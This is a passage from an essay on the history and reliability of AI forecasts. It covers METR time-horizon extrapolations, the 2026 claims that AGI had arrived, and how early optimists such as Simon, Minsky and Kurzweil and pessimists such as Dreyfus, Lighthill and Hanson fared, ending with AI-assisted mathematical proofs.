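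The calculation assumes that the doubling time will stay the same, but it has changed in the past. METR (2026) noted that its original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, reaching the month-long horizon would take 18 months. The pace could also increase again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study in which METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

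It also assumes that the 27 hours is about right. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 version of its task set, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about the human times barely affects the doubling time, but that a consistent error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would move the date by about four months either way, which is a modest error for this kind of forecast.

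A further assumption is that each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

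The most doubtful assumption is that METR's tasks resemble the other work people do. A computer can check the answers to most of them, and developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

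Internal data from OpenAI support the same conclusion. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up its own research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours on this work, about a tenth of METR's figure. From there, reaching a horizon of one working month would take six doublings, or nearly 22 months at METR's rate. The agents' success rate also varied widely by task, at 79% for checks on training runs but only 25% for complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

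Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the true rate is slower too. He compares OpenAI's internal data with horizons estimated from benchmark scores for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the internal horizon. He also found that the internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters' extrapolations implied, but four months is a short period for judging a trend. Some requests in real work may also be impossible for anyone, and failures on those are not evidence of how far models are from human ability.

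Even if every assumption held, the result would be a date when AI could complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability. A date for strong AI would also have to include the time needed for everything else people can do, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman called it a "generational leap" and told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), though he left users to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He mentioned the 100,000 or so Nvidia chips used to train the model, and investors paid little attention (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Huang had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot,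 2026).

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post. This shows that people close to the model drew very different practical conclusions from it. It doesn't contradict Brockman, because one can believe that AGI has arrived and still want to slow down.

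Neither man defined AGI, but both companies had done so before. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Nvidia's definition requires top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields. That is an easy standard for a machine trained on text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10%. OpenAI's charter sets a much harder standard, which is that AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that matched the professional on about 21% of freelance projects had not met that standard.

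The psychologist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees, but accuses Marcus of switching to a harder standard. Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, with its ten ordinary abilities, but now pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. Several of these tasks, such as writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality, are closer to superintelligence. Forrester's criticism seems fair, because a person who can't win a Pulitzer still has general intelligence, and a machine shouldn't have to win one to qualify. But Marcus could also have used the easier definition against Huang, because nobody had published Astra's scores on it.

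AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, which include the imitation game, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree and doing jobs that people are paid to do. It found evidence of ability in several areas, including mathematics, using a computer and learning unfamiliar games. For some tests, including the imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and no one had tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. ARC Prize, whose games gave Astra its most striking result, had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

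AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still awaiting independent review when AGI Society wrote its report. According to OpenAI, a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

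The evidence from September 2026 did not show that Astra had the general ability of a capable adult. It failed most of the freelance projects, and nobody had tested it on many other things people can do. But its failures were not a reliable sign that such ability was far off, because two months later Claude Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects as Astra had.

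## How did the optimistic forecasts turn out?

Herbert Simon announced that machines had reached a historic level of intelligence long before Brockman and Huang did. In November 1957 he told a banquet of operations researchers that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He and other founders of AI also made forecasts with specific dates. Most of those dates have passed, so we can check the forecasts, as long as we go by what the forecasters wrote.

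### A summer at Dartmouth

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people to work together at Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in one summer.

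That is far less than a promise of strong AI by September 1956, and it is too vague to score easily. Newell and Simon brought their theorem-proving program, Logic Theorist, to the workshop. It was arguably a significant advance, but they had developed it elsewhere. The best evidence comes from John McCarthy, the lead proposer, who said fifty years later that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". He is quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

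Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the Dartmouth proposal "wildly inaccurate", but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time. Its four signatories included Claude Shannon and the engineer Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's first mass-produced scientific computer. All four knew as much about computers as anyone did, but they couldn't know how long a generally intelligent machine might take to build because nobody had yet tried to build one.

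### Four predictions for 1967

Simon gave his 1957 talk on behalf of himself and Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They made four predictions for the ten years ending in November 1967.

| Prediction | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in May 1997 | 29½ years |
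| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a loose reading, 2026 on a strict one | 29 or 59 years |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Came true, but with no agreed date | Unknown |
| Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | Not yet true on any strict reading | 59 years so far |

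The evidence behind these predictions was thin, as the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show. Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". He mentioned the Logic Theorist, a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that could play basic chess. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read about the program on which Simon based the chess prediction, and who recalled laughing because he knew too much about chess.

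Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion in a six-game match almost 40 years after Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would take the title within ten. It never formally held the title, and IBM retired it without a rematch, but the win is close enough to what they had in mind.

The theorem is harder to date. In *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Beeson describes a case from 1966, just inside the ten years, when someone using a theorem-proving program noticed that an equation it had derived answered an open question. The result was new, but a person had spotted it. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Beeson does not count this either, because the mathematicians had reduced the problem to 1,476 cases and the computer only checked them.

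He dates success to 1996, when EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had suggested that three short equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski and others had studied the problem without solving it. EQP ran for eight days and produced a 15-line proof.

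However, Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" an important theorem, and a human had proposed the one EQP proved. It is also not obvious that this theorem is important. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, a survey from the early 2000s, Colton read the prediction strictly and concluded that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important.

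AI settled the question of importance in November 2026 by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. The strict version probably came true that month, when an AI generated a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how hard it is to multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2.

Simon reported in 1957 that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the results "aesthetically interesting". Beeson writes that even professors of music cannot tell pieces by David Cope's programs from Mozart, Beethoven and Bach. He adds that the music prediction required much less and that computers met it much earlier. Since Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to agree, any exact date for when it was met is a matter of opinion.

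Except on a generous reading, the psychology prediction failed, because most psychologists still state their theories in ordinary language or as statistical relationships. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it, the prediction also allowed theories to take the form of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". A generous reader could count the fact that psychologists often describe memory in terms of storage and retrieval.

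### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He made it in a 1960 essay, so its deadline was 1980, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. It was plainly wrong. Even in November 2026, the best AI agent failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, all of which could be done on a computer.

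Muehlhauser thinks the sentence sounds more extreme alone than in context, because Simon went on to predict that people would keep what economists call a "comparative advantage" in many jobs. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or look after 2 patients, while a person can process 1 invoice or look after 1 patient. The machine is better at both. But for each patient the machine looks after, 50 invoices go unprocessed, compared with 1 for the person, so it makes sense to leave the patients to people.

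The example shows that people can have a comparative advantage even when machines can do everything better. Read in context, Simon's forecast for jobs is therefore milder, but his claim about what machines would be able to do is just as strong.

Simon's forecast about jobs was much more accurate. He expected people to keep doing work that needed flexible problem-solving, face-to-face contact, or movement over rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well", perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI.

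### Within a generation

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that within a generation machines would be able to do nearly every kind of intellectual work and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved." If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, which was at least about thirty years too early. By 1997 a machine could beat the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation.

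People more often quote Minsky from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in *Life* magazine. In it, Darrach (1970) quotes him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. According to Darrach, many other researchers thought this was a little wishful and said, "give us 15 years".

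Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser lists good reasons to distrust the article. It gives Turing's first name as Ronald and misspells the name of its subject, the robot Shakey. It reports that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. One of Shakey's makers said that Darrach never saw the demonstration he describes.

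Minsky's memory may not be reliable either. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky saying so before 1981. It is fairest to set aside the magazine quotation and judge him on the 1967 forecast, which he certainly wrote.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing during the war, revised his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far beyond any human, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994, though the two targets are not quite the same.

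### Dates from hardware

Later optimists relied more on the growth of computing power. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He knew that enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

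Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but his wider range of dates has not yet passed. Superhuman intelligence is harder to achieve than strong AI, though he would also have counted people whose minds had merged closely with computers or whom biologists had improved. He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected software to be difficult, and thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

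The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the hardware argument in detail in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion calculations a second to match the brain, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by 2030. Hardware reached it earlier than he expected. By 2020, a games console costing about $500 could do roughly that many calculations a second. Moravec also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, a forecast that runs until 2038.

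Ray Kurzweil used the same trend but a different estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put it at 20 million billion calculations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2019. Computers at that price turned out to be more than a hundred times too slow, and a games console that matches Moravec's lower figure is still not intelligent. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a 2,000-fold difference in the brain estimate moves the predicted date by about 16 years, so the choice of estimate can affect the date more than any assumption about the trend.

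The dates Kurzweil gave for his main forecasts are still to come. He expects human-level AI by 2029, the year his bet with Mitchell Kapor ends, and the singularity by 2045. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the predictions in his 1999 book and found them "surprisingly good". However, Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which the researchers take as a reason to doubt his later forecasts. Many of the predictions they checked were about everyday technology, so they are only weak evidence about strong AI.

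### Right feat, wrong route

Some of these forecasters got only the timing wrong, while others were also wrong about the method. Turing's 1950 forecast came true late, but the machines that fulfilled it had acquired most of their knowledge through learning, as he had recommended. Simon and Newell expected progress to come from heuristics modelled on human thinking, but Deep Blue won at chess mainly by brute search. It therefore lacked the broader abilities they had expected of a chess champion.

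The Robbins proof is a less clear case. EQP sorted through millions of possibilities over eight days, but Argonne National Laboratory also credits the logic and strategy that guided the search.

The Dartmouth proposers were wrong about what was holding them back. They wrote that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity" but their inability to write programs that made full use of it. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. Today's language models need far more computing power than the phone had, and their developers never wrote the precise description of intelligence that the proposal assumed was possible. The models are neural networks, though, and the proposal did list "neuron nets"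 among its topics.

Shannon came closer. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component had an easily described function. This describes neural networks well, although modern ones run on digital chips rather than on the new kind of computer he imagined. He gave no date for such a machine, and in 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two.

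The early optimists were wrong about more than dates, so extending their deadlines does not correct their forecasts. The chess champion and the Robbins proof both took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed. Extending Simon's twenty years for "any work that a man can do" by the same factor gives 2040. That date may turn out to be right, but the calculation is no reason to believe it. Both feats required much faster computers and new methods, and nothing in the original forecasts showed how long those would take.

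### Was there always hype?

Many people have concluded from this record that AI researchers always promise strong AI within a couple of decades. Muehlhauser tested that impression by reading or skimming several histories of the field and tracking down the original sources of many forecasts. He also asked himself whether he would have believed the forecasts at the time.

He found that optimism about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, though even then not everyone shared it. In 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". In the earliest known survey, conducted in 1972, a group of 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in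 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

Muehlhauser's figures show that most of these scientists did not share the boldest hopes. But the 50 years ended in 2022, so about 59% of their answers have proved too early.

After about 1973, when funding had begun to fall, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three dated between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. One of them checked and completed orders for the computer company DEC and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues what might follow if expectations rose too high.

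"Repeated over-hype" is therefore a fair description only if it includes hype about commercial products. Muehlhauser calls the evidence on the 1980s mixed, and there are some signs of larger hopes, such as Japan's ten-year plan, announced in 1981, to build intelligent computers. But on his account, the founders' confidence that strong AI was near did not return when funding did.

Muehlhauser's study has limits, most of which he points out himself. It was not systematic, and most early AI papers contain nothing about the pace of progress, so doubters may have left fewer written records than enthusiasts. About 70% of the 65 forecasts in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews. People who know what happened later also can't easily judge what would have persuaded them in 1960. Muehlhauser guesses that he might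 have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

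## How did the pessimistic forecasts turn out?

Shannon and Pierce doubted the pace of progress, but other sceptics said machines would never do certain things. In 1950 Turing collected claims that no machine would ever have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, make someone fall in love with it, or do anything really new.

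A forecast with a deadline can be checked when the date arrives, but a claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong at any time and never confirmed. Several of the claims on Turing's list have proved wrong. Computers now learn from experience, use words properly and make mistakes, and some people have fallen in love with chatbots. It is harder to judge whether a machine can enjoy strawberries, because that depends on whether it has feelings.

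Turing noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly and could each do only one job, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also predicted that if a machine did do one of these things, people who were told how it worked would find the method "really rather base" and remain unimpressed.

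### Dreyfus and the digital computer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave reasons for his pessimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In 1960, the maker of a program that proved theorems in school geometry wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but the prediction failed. An admirer of the program credited it with a proof that great mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

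Dreyfus thought people could do three things that programs could not: keep facts at the edge of awareness, tell what is essential from what is not, and leave an ambiguity unresolved until it matters. One of his examples raises the problem of relevance that Fodor later described. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner may decide the race. No program could check every fact of that kind.

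Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI has held up well. Muehlhauser considers it largely correct and "for roughly the right reasons", and Armstrong and colleagues find it more impressive because Dreyfus was an outsider with no training in computing. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government stopped paying for translation research.

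Dreyfus did worse on chess. He was right that the programs of 1965 were poor; one had lost to a ten-year-old novice. But he also argued that heuristic chess programs would run into a fundamental limit. He reasoned that a program needs a definition of "danger" to judge a position. Whether a piece is in danger may depend on whether a forced checkmate is possible, and defining that may require knowing which pieces are in danger. The programmer must therefore settle for either a crude definition or a circular one. Crude definitions turned out to be enough, because a program that looks far enough ahead can find the danger by search. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus.

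Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could, which is a fair description of Dreyfus's argument about chess.

Dreyfus's largest mistake was about computers in general. He thought no digital computer program could handle riddles, translate natural languages or recognize distorted patterns. He expected progress on these tasks to need "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing prototype, and he wrote that digital machines were near the limit of what they could do. Ordinary digital chips now do all three tasks. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed humans in all of Dreyfus's four stagnant areas except problem solving.

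Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by pointing out that he used "digital computer" loosely, often meaning one programmed by the methods of the time. Armstrong and colleagues reply that the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit on AI itself, whatever Dreyfus later said he had meant. The text supports them, since Dreyfus concluded that people could do nothing directly to build intelligent machines until they had some other kind of device. He was right that intelligence would need a different organisation from the programs he studied, but he did not foresee that engineers could simulate it on the hardware they already had.

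In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus expanded the argument and put more emphasis on the body. He held that people understand their surroundings through their physical skills and needs. Language models have weakened this claim for conversation, though it may still be true of other abilities.

One of his suggestions worked well. In 1965 he recommended that people and computers work together, and he thought a chess player who could ask a machine to calculate selected lines would be formidable. Players began trying this in tournaments in 1998, and for some years a person with a computer could beat either one playing alone.

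### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. It published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of work on practical automation and computer models of the brain. He condemned the research meant to connect the two. He called this research "building robots", though it also included general problem-solving programs.

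His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves. Looking ahead ten moves, five by each player, means considering about 35¹⁰, or 2.8 million billion, sequences. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two moves further ahead. Lighthill concluded that faster machines would not make general methods work, and that programs succeeded only when people built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject.

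He applied this conclusion widely. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", called the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and noted that the best chess programs played like good club amateurs. Some respected scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he sided with researchers who thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge by the end of the 20th century.

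Lighthill was right about this, and his correspondents were wrong. He also expected AI to split over the next 25 years into specialities tied to their applications, which is roughly what happened when companies took up expert systems. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) reports that he told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". His forecasts about particular tasks were less accurate. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and home computers could take dictation.

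Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion, but it stops only programs that try to examine every possibility. Human chess players face the same number of possibilities and manage by considering only a few good moves. Lighthill believed that a machine could get this kind of judgement only from human experts, and reported that learning programs were not considered applicable to chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human knowledge beyond the rules, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

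Critics also attacked the survey's framework. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland answered that the research Lighthill condemned had its own clear aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill described his survey as a highly personal view after two months of study.

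Historians disagree about how much damage the Lighthill report did. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who was a young researcher in Edinburgh at the time, blames it for drastic cuts in Britain and around the world. Muehlhauser found conflicting accounts. One history says the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities, while another says AI's "boomtimes" began in 1975, because hopes of useful applications kept overall funding up. Britain restored AI funding in the 1980s through the national Alvey programme.

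The council may have wanted a negative answer. Agar found that it had steered Lighthill beforehand, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that it was worried about costs. A funding body that acts on a pessimistic forecast can help make it true, so slow progress in Britain after 1973 is poor evidence that Lighthill judged the difficulty correctly.

### Two to four hundred years

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, tried to replace such impressions with a measurement. *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012) describes his return to a conference on AI and probability after 21 years. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Judges found 27% of the sentences true and 8% relevant to what mattered in the video.

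Hanson guessed that in twenty years his part of the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Several colleagues roughly agreed. At that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, leaving 180 to 380 after the twenty already gone. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

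He went on asking experts until 2017. The last column below extends some of their answers at a constant pace.

| Expert | Subfield | Year added | Progress in 20 years | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
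| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5990 |

Few people would now defend most of these dates. Five years after Husfeldt's answer, ChatGPT was explaining school mathematics to millions of users. Robotic grasping has changed much less.

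The forecasts wrongly assumed that progress would continue at a constant pace. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years, or 0.25 percentage points a year. At that pace, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. If the pace instead doubles immediately and again every three years, the next six three-year periods add 1.5, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 points. The total is then 99.5%, so the field reaches human level in about 18 years. These numbers are invented, but they show how heavily the forecast depends on whether progress speeds up.

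Hanson had considered this and asked every expert whether progress was accelerating. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one had seen any acceleration. But the experts could report only on the past, and the first answers came just before a neural network won the 2012 image-recognition contest. In 2015 and 2016, experts in data analysis, language and robotics told Hanson that progress had sped up in the last few years. Anyone who took those replies seriously would have had to stop extrapolating in a straight line.

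The method also treated each subfield separately, so it made no allowance for a single technique that advanced many subfields at once, as language models did for translation, question answering and explanation. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* mentions the assumption that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, and warns that some important subfields may not exist yet.

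Another of Hanson's forecasts is still open. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he puts his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and offers to bet that it will not come within thirty years. He bases this on AI's small and slowly growing share of the economy. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he also thinks progress is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

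### Go, mathematics tests and olympiads

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. The game allows about 250 moves in a typical position, too many for Deep Blue's kind of search to work. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take ten more years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and two years after Coulom's.

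In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that Go calls for "global intuition and detailed counting out". This describes quite well what AlphaGo did on a digital computer. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, then searched ahead from the best candidates.

Later forecasters gave numbers, which makes their errors easier to measure. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for paid forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022. Late that month Google announced a model that scored about 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. But they overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

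In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament for the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, gave 2.3%, and specialists in the field gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One such miss could be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 cases. But the same forecasters also underestimated results on several other AI benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

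People also remember striking misses better than ordinary ones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews AI experts' predictions for a list of milestones and counts six that they expected too early and six that they expected too late.

### The proofs of 2026

When researchers released the FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to resist AI "for several years at least". Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of an even harder tier that the researchers had since added. Tao's 2023 forecast was more accurate. He predicted that AI of 2026, properly used, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research.

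AI that could do original research seemed further away. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median forecast of about 43 years, or around 2059, for AI that could routinely think up and prove theorems fit for leading journals.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, and a version of 76,000 lines followed within the week.

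Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released the AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*^2.25 operations. Doubling the tables' size therefore takes about 4.8 times as much work, compared with 8 times for the method taught in schools. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the answer is no and that an internal Anthropic model found the counterexample.

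These results bear on the last item in Turing's list, that a machine can never do anything really new. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered that machines often surprised him, and that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow out of what they had been taught. A sceptic can still point out that Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, at least until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That objection is weaker for the other two results. The machine's answer on the matrix exponent was also surprising in Turing's sense, since many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

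### Pessimistic claims that still stand

Some pessimists argued that AI would change the economy slowly. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise productivity by at most about 0.66% in ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that he expected AI to profitably affect (4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4%). So far nothing has clearly contradicted him. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman put the effect of building data centres at about 0.3% of American GDP and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

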